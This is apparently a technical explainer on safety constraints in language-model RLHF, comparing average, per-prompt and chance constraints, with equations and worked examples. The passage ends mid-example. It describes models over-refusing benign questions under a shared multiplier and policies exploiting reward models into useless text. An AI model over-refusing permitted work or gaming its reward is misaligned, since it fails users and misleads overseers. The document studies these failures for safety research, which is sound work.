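# Expected-cost and per-prompt safety constraints in language model alignment

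## What is a safety constraint in language model training?

A safety constraint limits how harmful a language model's answers may be while developers train it to be helpful. Developers usually impose it late in training, once the model can write fluent text and follow instructions. Enforcing the limit requires measuring harm, so a second model scores each answer for harmfulness, and training then raises helpfulness as much as possible without exceeding the limit.

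Safety constraints vary in strictness. A strict one requires every answer to score as safe. A looser one requires the answers to each question to be safe on average, and a still looser one requires only that the average over all questions be safe. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) starts with a constraint on every answer but relaxes it to a constraint on the overall average. A lot of later work tries to recover the strictness lost in that step.

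### Prompts, responses and the reward model

A prompt $x$ is the text a user sends, and a response $y$ is the model's answer. The model generates a response one word or word fragment at a time and picks each piece partly at random, so it can refuse a prompt once and answer the same prompt in detail the next time. Researchers therefore describe the model as a *policy*, a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. They write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters.

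Developers usually train for helpfulness with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes in three steps. They first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments about which of two responses is better and use them to fit a *reward model* $R(y,x)$, which gives higher scores to responses people prefer. Finally, the policy answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Each prompt and its response form a complete episode, so unlike a move in a game, a response does not determine what comes next.

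The reward model learns from comparisons through a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. It sets the probability that people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ at

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(y_w,x) - R(y_l,x)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. This is harmless for a reward, but it causes problems when a score has to be compared with a fixed limit.

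A reward model only approximates human judgment, and a policy that trains against it for too long can end up with text that scores well and is useless. Lambert's examples include repeated text, changes of language and a surplus of special characters. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

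$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

In words: take responses from the policy under training, compare how probable the two models make each of them, and average the logarithm of the ratio. The result is zero if the two models give identical distributions. It is large if the policy often gives responses that the reference model would almost never give. The training goal then becomes

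$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[R(y,x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, $D$ is the distribution of training prompts, and $\beta$ sets the price of drift.

### Why harm gets its own score

Judgments of helpfulness and harm can conflict, although one score could in principle cover both. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic collected the two kinds of judgment separately and found that scorers fitted mainly to one quality did much worse than chance on the other. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a user asks for help in becoming a serial killer. A careful plan is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

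A single score may still work. Bai and colleagues also trained scorers on a mixture of both datasets, and the resulting assistants were helpful where appropriate and politely refused harmful requests. Dai and colleagues argue for separate scores on more practical grounds. Their annotators agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% when they gave one overall verdict. A separate harm score also gives developers a quantity they can limit.

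The two goals do not always conflict. In one experiment in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), a model trained on reward alone, with no harm score, still won 60.7% of harmlessness comparisons against the model it started from. Safe RLHF won 76.5% in the same experiment, so the explicit limit still improved harmlessness considerably.

### How the cost model gets its zero

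The harm scorer in Safe RLHF is the *cost model*, $C(y,x)$, which assigns higher costs to more harmful responses. To train it, Dai and colleagues had annotators first label each prompt-response pair as safe or unsafe. A pair was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, including hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. Annotators then ranked two responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

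The rankings alone cannot say where safety begins. Both responses in a pair may be safe, or both unsafe, and the Bradley–Terry formula looks only at the gap between their scores. Adding 10 to every cost would leave every ranking as it was. The labels supply the missing fixed point. The cost model learns by minimizing

$$
\begin{aligned}
L_C = {}&-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(C(y_w,x) - C(y_l,x)\big)\big] \\
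&- \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_w\, C(y_w,x)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_l\, C(y_l,x)\big)\big],
\end{aligned}
$$

where $y_w$ is now the more harmful response of the pair, and the sign $s$ is $+1$ for an unsafe response and $-1$ for a safe one. The top line rewards correct rankings. The bottom line is small only when unsafe responses have costs above zero and safe responses have costs below it.

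Dai and colleagues explain the safety labels with an imaginary response $y_0$ on the border between safe and unsafe, where the cost is zero. Each label then acts as one more comparison, marking the response as more harmful than $y_0$ if it is unsafe and less harmful if it is safe. The estimated probability that a response is unsafe is $\sigma(C(y,x))$, so a cost of 2 corresponds to about 88%, $-2$ to about 12%, and zero to even odds.

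Training on safety labels makes the cost model much better at telling safe responses from unsafe ones. In the conference version of the paper, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a scorer on the first round's harm rankings without the labels. It predicted rankings with 69.5% accuracy but safety labels with only 55.4%, and no cut-off separated safe responses from unsafe ones. The full cost model for that round reached 74.47% on rankings and 95.62% on labels. Label accuracy was about 85% in the next two rounds, so the zero line is an estimate, and any constraint based on it is subject to the cost model's errors.

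### From every response to the average

With a zero line in place, Dai and colleagues first write their goal in its strict form, as equation 9 of the 2023 preprint:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[R(y,x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(y,x) \le 0 \ \text{ for all } x \sim D,\ y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x).$$

This is an *every-response constraint*, which means that no response the policy can give to any prompt may score above zero. The paper sets it aside in the next paragraph because guaranteeing safety for all possible responses is "not straightforward using RL methods". It is difficult because training uses only a sample of responses, while a language model gives some probability, however small, to an enormous number of texts.

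Their replacement, in equations 10 and 11, is

$$\max_\theta\ J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le 0,$$

$$J_R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[R(y,x)], \qquad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[C(y,x)] + d.$$

This is an *average constraint*, which requires the mean cost over all prompts and responses to be at most $-d$. Dai and colleagues set $d$ to 0 in their first round of training and to 3 in the next two, so in those later rounds the mean cost had to be $-3$ or lower. They introduce $d$ to control the probability of harmful responses, but it does so only indirectly. Limiting the mean does not determine how many responses have a cost above zero, because very safe responses can offset unsafe ones.

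With $d = 3$, neither constraint implies the other. A policy whose every response costs exactly $-1$ satisfies the every-response constraint and breaks the average one. A policy with a mean of $-4$ satisfies the average constraint and may still give some users dangerous answers. Between the two lies the *per-prompt constraint*, which takes an average over responses but not over prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[C(y,x)] \le \text{threshold} \quad \text{for every prompt } x.$$

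Reinforcement learning has a long history of constraining averages. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) divide constraints into those that limit an expected value and those that must hold with probability 1. They explain that expected-value constraints are popular because they have the same mathematical form as the reward. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so an algorithm built to maximize reward can handle the constraint with little change. They add that constraints that must hold with probability 1 usually bring more safety and less reward. The survey assumes that costs lie between 0 and 1, so a safe action can have a cost no lower than 0. This assumption does not carry over to Safe RLHF, where a learned cost model also gives scores far below zero.

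Notation and terminology vary between papers. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the mean cost must not exceed the threshold $d$, so $d$ has the opposite sign from the $d$ in Safe RLHF. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) writes the threshold as $C_{limit}$. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls the average constraint the "expected safety constraint".

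### How a multiplier enforces the average

Reinforcement learning algorithms maximize a score and have no built-in way to obey a side condition. Safe RLHF turns the condition into part of the score with a *multiplier* $\lambda$, a weight that works like a price on cost:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big].$$

Training adjusts the policy's parameters to minimize the bracketed expression, which favors more reward and less cost. It also adjusts the multiplier to maximize that expression, which increases the penalty on cost whenever $J_C$ is positive. In practice, the training loop runs as follows.

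1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the reward model and cost model score the responses.
2. The algorithm updates a running average of the costs and adds $d$. The result is its current estimate of $J_C$.
3. If the estimate is above zero, the policy is violating the constraint and $\lambda$ rises. If it is below zero, $\lambda$ falls.
4. The algorithm adjusts the policy to increase $(R - \lambda C)/(1+\lambda)$, less the penalty for drift, and the loop starts again.

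The exact rule for the third step is

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C(\theta_k),$$

where $k$ counts the updates and $\alpha$ sets their size. The logarithm keeps $\lambda$ above zero. In the third round Dai and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.04$, a starting value of $\lambda = 1$ and a threshold of $-3$. Suppose the average cost stands at $-1$. Most responses may well be safe by then, but $J_C$ is $-1 + 3 = 2$, the constraint fails, and one update lifts $\lambda$ from 1 to about 1.08. If the average cost were $-5$, $J_C$ would be $-2$ and $\lambda$ would drop to about 0.92. The division by $1+\lambda$ in the fourth step turns the price into shares. At $\lambda = 1$ reward and cost count equally, and at $\lambda = 3$ cost has three quarters of the weight.

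A developer could also use a fixed weight. Dai and colleagues tried seven, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 and below or 5 and above improved one goal at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller gains than the adaptive multiplier. A few months earlier, *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset paper from an overlapping group, had already reported a fine-tuning run with an adaptive weight on cost.

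Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this training on Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Human annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. Human ratings of helpfulness also rose. These improvements cannot be attributed to the multiplier alone, because each round also used new annotations and newly trained reward and cost models, and from the second round on the researchers added prompts that had drawn harmful responses from the previous version. The remaining 2.45% does not violate the constraint, because a constraint on the average allows some harmful responses.

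### The 2023 baseline and its successors

Safe RLHF is still the usual starting point. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) treats its objective as the standard one for constrained RLHF. Other papers keep the split between reward and cost but replace the limit. Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the finished model meets the average constraint, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical one. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that the average, as a single statistic, can miss rare catastrophic responses, so they constrain the whole distribution of costs relative to a reference policy. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's parameters frozen and trades reward against cost while the model is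 writing its response.

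## How can a model be safe on average and unsafe on some prompts?

A model can meet a limit on average cost and still give unsafe answers, because very safe answers elsewhere bring the average down. Peng, Guo and colleagues, in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, illustrate this with a dataset of two prompts. The model's response to prompt $x_1$ has a cost of $-10$, and its response to prompt $x_2$ has a cost of 5. If both prompts are equally common, the average is

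$$\frac{-10 + 5}{2} = -2.5.$$

The average constraint holds, although the response to $x_2$ is unsafe. The cost of that response could rise to 10 before the constraint failed. Peng and colleagues call this effect *safety compensation*, where surplus safety on some prompts or responses offsets violations on others. It also occurred in their training experiments, where one model met the average limit while nearly half of its responses were unsafe.

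### Where the compensation comes from

A model can satisfy the average constraint and still give unsafe responses because costs can be negative and the constraint averages over both prompts and the responses to each prompt. Removing one of these three features leaves the other two in place.

When costs are averaged, making an already safe response safer can offset an unsafe one. The cost model in Safe RLHF puts the probability that a response is unsafe at $\sigma(C)$, which is 0.7% at a cost of $-5$ and 0.005% at a cost of $-10$. Few users would notice the difference, but lowering one response's cost from $-5$ to $-10$ offsets another response with a cost of 5, which is 99.3% likely to be unsafe.

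In the worst case, this credit lets a model satisfy the constraint even when almost all of its responses are unsafe. Suppose the cost model never gives a score below $-10$. If 99% of responses score 0.1 and the other 1% score $-10$, the average is $-0.001$, so the constraint holds even though 99% of responses are unsafe. Under the same assumption, even the threshold of $-3$ from the later rounds of Safe RLHF would permit almost 70% of responses to be unsafe. The final model did far better, but the constraint alone does not guarantee this.

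A low average limits how often a nonnegative quantity can be large, but only loosely. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) measure how far fine-tuning a model for a new task lowers the probability of known safe responses. They write $Z \ge 0$ for this degradation on one example, $\mu$ for the limit on its mean and $\tau > \mu$ for the largest acceptable degradation. They prove that for any share $\alpha$ with $\alpha\tau < \mu$, the mean can stay within its limit while a share $\alpha$ of examples exceeds $\tau$. The proof sets the degradation just above $\tau$ for that share of examples and at zero for the rest.

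For instance, with $\mu = 0.05$ and $\tau = 0.4$, a tenth of the examples can degrade by 0.5 if the rest do not degrade at all. By Markov's inequality, at most $\mu/\tau$ of the examples, here 12.5%, can degrade by more than $\tau$.

Averaging over responses hides occasional failures on a prompt that the model usually handles well. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard test collections, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, under different random seeds and temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words). Another model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

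The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. One request for harmful instructions received 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full answers. Not all of this variation is dangerous. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable group, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm met Larsen's definition of unstable. Some label changes came from errors by the labelling model.

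Even very rare failures matter when many people use a model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the *elicitation probability* of a query as the probability that a response to it shows some unwanted behavior. Many queries had an elicitation probability above zero but below 1%, including attempts at misuse that the models nearly always refused. If $n$ queries have elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the probability of at least one bad response is

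$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i).$$

For 1,000 queries at 0.1% each, this comes to 63%.

A model can answer a rare prompt badly every time and still be safe on average. A prompt that makes up one in 10,000 of the total and has a cost of 20 adds only 0.002 to the average cost. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) argue in *Every Sample Counts* that whether a model meets a limit on a given input depends on how difficult the input is and how well the training data represent it. Rare and difficult prompts are therefore the most likely to get unsafe answers even when the average is satisfactory.

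### Five ways to write the limit

Two quantities describe how a policy treats a single prompt $x$, namely the mean cost of its responses and the probability that a response is unsafe:

$$\bar C_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[C(y,x)], \qquad p_\theta(x) = \Pr_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[C(y,x) > 0].$$

The table uses them to define five constraints. All five set the boundary between safe and unsafe at zero, and $\delta$ is a tolerated probability such as 1%.

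| Constraint | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\bar C_\theta(x)] \le 0$ | The mean cost over all prompts and responses is at most zero. |
| Per-prompt | $\bar C_\theta(x) \le 0$ for every $x$ | The mean cost is at most zero on each prompt. |
| Pooled chance | $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[p_\theta(x)] \le \delta$ | A random response to a random prompt is unsafe with probability at most $\delta$. |
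| Per-prompt chance | $p_\theta(x) \le \delta$ for every $x$ | On each prompt, a random response is unsafe with probability at most $\delta$. |
| Every-response | $C(y,x) \le 0$ for every $x$ and every $y$ with $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) > 0$ | No response that the policy can give is unsafe. |

A *chance constraint* limits how often violations occur, either across random prompts and responses (the pooled version) or across random responses to a given prompt (the per-prompt version). Entesari and Fazlyab limit the share of safety examples that degrade too much. Each example comes with one fixed safe response, so only the choice of example is random. Jones and colleagues use another variant, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level.

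The every-response constraint implies the other four. If no cost is above zero, no mean is above zero either, and the probability of a violation is zero. A per-prompt constraint implies the average constraint, because an average of numbers that are all at most zero is itself at most zero. In the same way, a per-prompt chance constraint implies the pooled one. This gives two chains:

$$\text{every-response} \Rightarrow \text{per-prompt} \Rightarrow \text{average},$$

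$$\text{every-response} \Rightarrow \text{per-prompt chance} \Rightarrow \text{pooled chance}.$$

No other implication holds in general, as the following counterexamples show for $\delta$ = 1%.

| Constraint that holds | Constraint that fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Per-prompt | Two equally common prompts have costs of $-10$ and 5. |
| Per-prompt | Pooled chance | On every prompt, half the responses cost $-10$ and half cost 5. The mean is $-2.5$, but half the responses are unsafe. |
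| Per-prompt chance | Average | On every prompt, 99% of responses cost $-1$ and 1% cost 200. The mean is 1.01. |
| Pooled chance | Per-prompt chance | The policy answers 1% of prompts unsafely every time and the rest safely every time. |
| Per-prompt chance | Every-response | On every prompt, one response in 200 is unsafe. |

The first chain needs a common threshold, so it does not hold for the stricter average limit in Safe RLHF's later rounds.

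A limit on mean cost takes account of how bad a violation is, but safe responses can offset unsafe ones. A chance constraint, which limits the probability of a violation, permits no such offset but treats a cost of 200 the same as a cost of 0.1. Hounie and colleagues object to chance constraints because they allow arbitrarily large violations as long as these are rare.

### What changes when a response is either safe or unsafe

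Some developers have no graded cost, only a label for each response. Let $C_{01}(y,x)$ be 1 if the response is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Its average is

$$\mathbb{E}[C_{01}(y,x)] = 1 \cdot \Pr[\text{unsafe}] + 0 \cdot \Pr[\text{safe}] = \Pr[\text{unsafe}].$$

An average constraint on this cost with a threshold of $\delta$ is therefore exactly the pooled chance constraint, and a per-prompt constraint on it is the per-prompt chance constraint. In their survey, Wachi and colleagues use the same step to turn a limit on visits to unsafe states into an ordinary limit on expected cost.

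With a 0/1 cost, a response far inside the safe region counts the same as one that is barely safe, but the expected cost still averages over both prompts and sampled responses. Consider two models that both meet a pooled limit of 1% unsafe responses. Model A always answers 1% of prompts unsafely and all others safely. Model B gives an unsafe response 1% of the time on every prompt. Over a million prompts, each model produces about 10,000 unsafe responses.

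A user who happens to send one of Model A's bad prompts will get an unsafe answer every time they ask. With Model B, an ordinary user rarely sees an unsafe answer to any prompt, but someone who wants one can keep asking. After 100 attempts at the same prompt, the probability of at least one unsafe answer is 63%. Model B satisfies a per-prompt chance constraint of 1%, but Model A does not.

A pooled limit restricts how many prompts can fail badly. By Markov's inequality, a pooled limit of 1% means that at most 2% of prompts can draw unsafe responses half the time or more. The guarantee for any single prompt is much weaker. With 10,000 equally common prompts, a developer relying on the pooled limit alone would have to set it at 0.0001% to ensure that no prompt exceeded 1%.

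### Why a per-prompt limit survives a change in the mix of prompts

An average constraint holds for one particular mix of prompts, while a per-prompt constraint holds for every mix of the same prompts. To state this exactly, let $w(x) \ge 0$ be a weight for each prompt, with $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[w(x)] = 1$. A weight of 2 makes a prompt twice as common as it was in training, and a weight of 0 removes it. Then

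$$\bar C_\theta(x) \le 0 \ \text{ for every } x \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[w(x)\,\bar C_\theta(x)] \le 0 \ \text{ for every such } w,$$

where "every $x$" means every prompt that has some probability under $D$.

To prove this, first suppose the per-prompt constraint holds. The weights are nonnegative, so each product $w(x)\,\bar C_\theta(x)$ is at most zero, and so is the average of the products. For the other direction, suppose the constraint fails on a prompt $x^*$ that has probability $D(x^*) > 0$. Set $w(x^*) = 1/D(x^*)$ and give every other prompt a weight of zero. These weights average to 1, and the reweighted mean cost is $\bar C_\theta(x^*)$, which is above zero, so this reweighting breaks the average constraint. The same argument works for other thresholds, and for $p_\theta(x)$ with a limit of $\delta$.

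In the two-prompt example, let $q$ be the share of users who send $x_2$, the prompt with the unsafe answer. The average cost is

$$-10(1-q) + 5q = 15q - 10,$$

which is at most zero only while $q$ is at most two thirds. If $x_2$ grows to 80% of use, the average rises to 2. The model has not changed, but the average constraint that held in training now fails.

In *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (2023), Gibbs, Cherian and Candès proved a closely related result about prediction sets, which are ranges that should contain the true answer with a stated probability. A guarantee for every single input is equivalent to a family of average guarantees, one for each way of weighting the inputs. They then require only some of these average guarantees. Using only a constant weight gives the ordinary average guarantee, and using weights that pick out chosen groups gives a guarantee for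 each group. For a language model, the corresponding compromise would be a separate cost limit for each language or topic, which is stricter than a limit on the overall average and looser than a limit on each prompt.

Another compromise is to allow only modest changes in the mix. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) train a policy for the worst mix of prompts within a set distance of the training mix. They apply this to reward, but it also works for cost. Their main measure of distance is total variation, which in the two-prompt case is the change in $q$. If the two prompts start with equal shares, the average constraint still holds after any shift of up to one sixth.

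How much this matters depends on how much real use differs from the training mix, and in safety work the difference can be large. Developers often collect harmful prompts deliberately, as Dai and colleagues did from their second round onward. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, and real attacks may look much more like the benchmarks. A shift toward ordinary use could also lower the average cost, since most everyday questions are harmless.

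Developers can instead estimate the average on real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) does this for models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. This makes the mix of prompts more realistic, although the data exclude business customers and software that calls the models directly. The result is still a failure rate pooled across conversations, so it can be low even if the model fails every time on a few prompts.

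The per-prompt guarantee covers only prompts that have nonzero probability under $D$, because reweighting can make a training prompt more or less common but cannot add a new one. Users constantly write new prompts, and safety on these depends on whether the model responds to them as it does to similar training prompts. The guarantee also assumes that the costs are correct and that the policy's responses to each prompt stay the same after release.

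### Cumulative and state-wise constraints in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning drew similar distinctions before anyone applied them to language models. They typically study a robot or vehicle that takes a sequence of actions. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes two families of constraints. *Cumulative* constraints limit the total or mean cost of the whole sequence, or the probability that the total exceeds a threshold. *Instantaneous* constraints apply at each step.

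The difference is easy to see in physical tasks. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only over a stable surface. Careful handling at every other moment does not make up for one early release. They therefore require

$$C_i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \le w_i \quad \text{at every step } t,$$

where $s_t$ is the state, $a_t$ the action and $w_i$ the limit for the $i$-th kind of cost. They call this a *state-wise* constraint.

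If a language model's whole response counts as one action, the prompt is the starting state and the sequence has a single step. The average constraint is then a cumulative constraint, and the every-response constraint is a state-wise one in Zhao and colleagues' sense. The per-prompt constraint matches a third type, which Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, also call "statewise". It limits the expected total cost from each starting state separately:

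$$v_C^\pi(s) \le d \quad \text{for every starting state } s \text{ from which safety is possible}.$$

The shared name is confusing because Ma and colleagues still average over what happens after the start, while Zhao and colleagues do not average at all. Ma and colleagues criticize the usual approach because a limit on the average over starting states allows any particular state to be unsafe. This criticism applies directly to language models. They add that replacing the mean with a percentile does not fix the problem if the calculation still pools all starting states. The pooled chance constraint has the same weakness.

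Some language model papers divide generation more finely, treating each token as an action and the prompt plus the text so far as the state. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) defines the expected total cost from each starting text but limits its average over starting texts, so this is again an average constraint. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) instead requires the total cost to stay within a budget with probability 1.

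When a response has many steps, the expected number of unsafe steps can differ from the probability that at least one step is unsafe. Wachi and colleagues relate the two through Boole's inequality, which implies that the probability is never more than the expected number. If a response has 200 steps and each is unsafe with probability 0.005%, the expected number is 0.01, so the probability that the response contains an unsafe step is at most 1%. Limiting the expected number therefore also limits the probability of any violation, though it may be stricter than necessary.

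Ma and colleagues prove that if every starting state can be made safe, any policy that meets their statewise constraint also meets the average one. They also state a theorem that, under convexity assumptions, the statewise constraint achieves at least as much reward as the average one. These results can both hold only if the rewards are equal, because the best policy in a set cannot beat the best policy in a larger set that contains it. In experiments, their method earned higher rewards than earlier methods, but when every starting state can be made safe, such a gain must come from more effective training rather than from the stricter constraint.

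The condition that every state can be made safe often fails for vehicles. A car that can brake at 5 meters per second squared needs 40 meters to stop from 20 meters per second, so no policy can avoid hitting an obstacle 30 meters ahead. A language model can meet the condition more easily because it can refuse almost any request. A per-prompt limit can still be impossible to meet if the cost model scores even a refusal above the threshold, which becomes more likely as developers lower the threshold from 0 to $-3$.

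## Why does one multiplier for all prompts give uneven safety?

A single multiplier gives cost the same weight on every prompt. Training then reduces cost where doing so loses the least reward, which may be on harmless prompts rather than dangerous ones. The resulting policy can refuse ordinary questions more often and still answer most harmful ones. A formula for the best policy under an average constraint shows why, and it can be worked through in full with two prompts.

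### The best policy under an average constraint

Suppose that a policy can give each prompt any probability distribution over responses, with no restriction from the model's parameters. With a threshold of zero, the multiplier $\lambda$ turns the constrained problem into the maximization of

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[R(y,x) - \lambda C(y,x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

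This expression is called the Lagrangian. Once $\lambda$ is fixed, the bracket for one prompt does not depend on the policy's answers to any other, so each prompt can have its own solution. The solution is

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z_\lambda(x)} \exp\!\left(\frac{R(y,x) - \lambda C(y,x)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z_\lambda(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, solve this formula for $R - \lambda C$, which gives

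$$R(y,x) - \lambda C(y,x) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\lambda(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z_\lambda(x),$$

and substitute it into the bracket. The bracket becomes

$$\beta \log Z_\lambda(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\lambda(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi_\lambda$, so $\pi_\lambda$ is the unique best choice.

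According to the formula, the best policy starts from the reference model's probabilities, raises those of high-reward responses and lowers those of high-cost ones. For every prompt, each extra unit of cost multiplies a response's probability, relative to the alternatives, by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$. With $\lambda$ fixed, only differences in cost between responses to the same prompt matter. Adding 5 to the cost of every response to a prompt would not change the policy for that prompt, because $Z_\lambda(x)$ would cancel the addition. Whether a prompt's responses are safe in absolute terms can affect the policy only through $\lambda$, a single number that depends on all the prompts together.

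### Finding the multiplier

The right value of $\lambda$ comes from the highest value the Lagrangian can reach, which is known as the *dual function*:

$$D(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y,x) - \lambda C(y,x)}{\beta}\right)\right]\right].$$

If a policy meets the constraint, its mean cost is at most zero, so subtracting $\lambda$ times that cost cannot lower its score for any $\lambda \ge 0$. $D(\lambda)$ is therefore an upper bound on the objective (reward minus the penalty for drift) of any policy that meets the constraint. *Strong duality* means that the lowest of these bounds equals the best objective achievable under the constraint, so replacing the constraint with a cost penalty, at the $\lambda$ that gives the lowest bound, does not change the optimal value.

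Strong duality holds here under a mild assumption called *Slater's condition*, which requires at least one policy to meet the constraint with some margin. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) and *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) both assume this condition for their versions of the average constraint. For language models, this usually means assuming that a sufficiently cautious policy would be safe on average. The other requirements for strong duality hold automatically when the policy is unrestricted, because the objective is concave in the probabilities and the mean cost is linear in them.

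The slope of $D$ at $\lambda$ is minus the mean cost of $\pi_\lambda$. If the policy is safe enough on average at $\lambda = 0$, the best multiplier is zero. Otherwise, it is the value at which the mean cost is zero.

Huang and colleagues noticed that $D$ involves only responses from the reference model, so a developer can find the multiplier before any training. First, the reference model answers a set of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the answers. A standard numerical method then finds the $\lambda$ that minimizes $D$, and the developer trains the model once on the combined score $R - \lambda C$. Safe RLHF instead adjusts the multiplier throughout training, which requires fresh responses.

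They tested this on Alpaca-7B with 1,000 prompts and 128 responses to each. Their constraint requires the average safety score, which is the cost with its sign reversed, to exceed the reference model's by a chosen margin. For eight multipliers between 0.10 and 2.0, they compared the improvement predicted by the first stage with the improvement measured after training. At $\lambda = 0.75$, the prediction was 2.82 and the 95% confidence interval for the measured value was 2.49 to 3.07. Six of the eight predictions fell within their intervals, and in the other two cases the trained model was somewhat safer than predicted. All eight figures are averages over prompts, so they do not show how evenly the improvement was spread across prompts.

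In the first stage, the estimated multiplier stabilized with about 600 prompts, but it was too high when each prompt had fewer than about 100 responses, particularly for strict margins. Training took about 15 hours per model on one graphics processor. The researchers estimated 40 to 60 hours for Safe RLHF, which had not reported its running time. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* also calibrates a single multiplier on a small sample, but applies it during generation.

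### Two prompts and one multiplier

Suppose two prompts are equally common, one benign and one harmful. The model can answer each one fully or refuse, and the reference model does each half the time. Let $\beta = 1$.

| Prompt | Response | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Full answer | 2 | $-1$ |
| Benign | Refusal | 0 | $-4$ |
| Harmful | Full answer | 3 | 3 |
| Harmful | Refusal | 0 | $-1$ |

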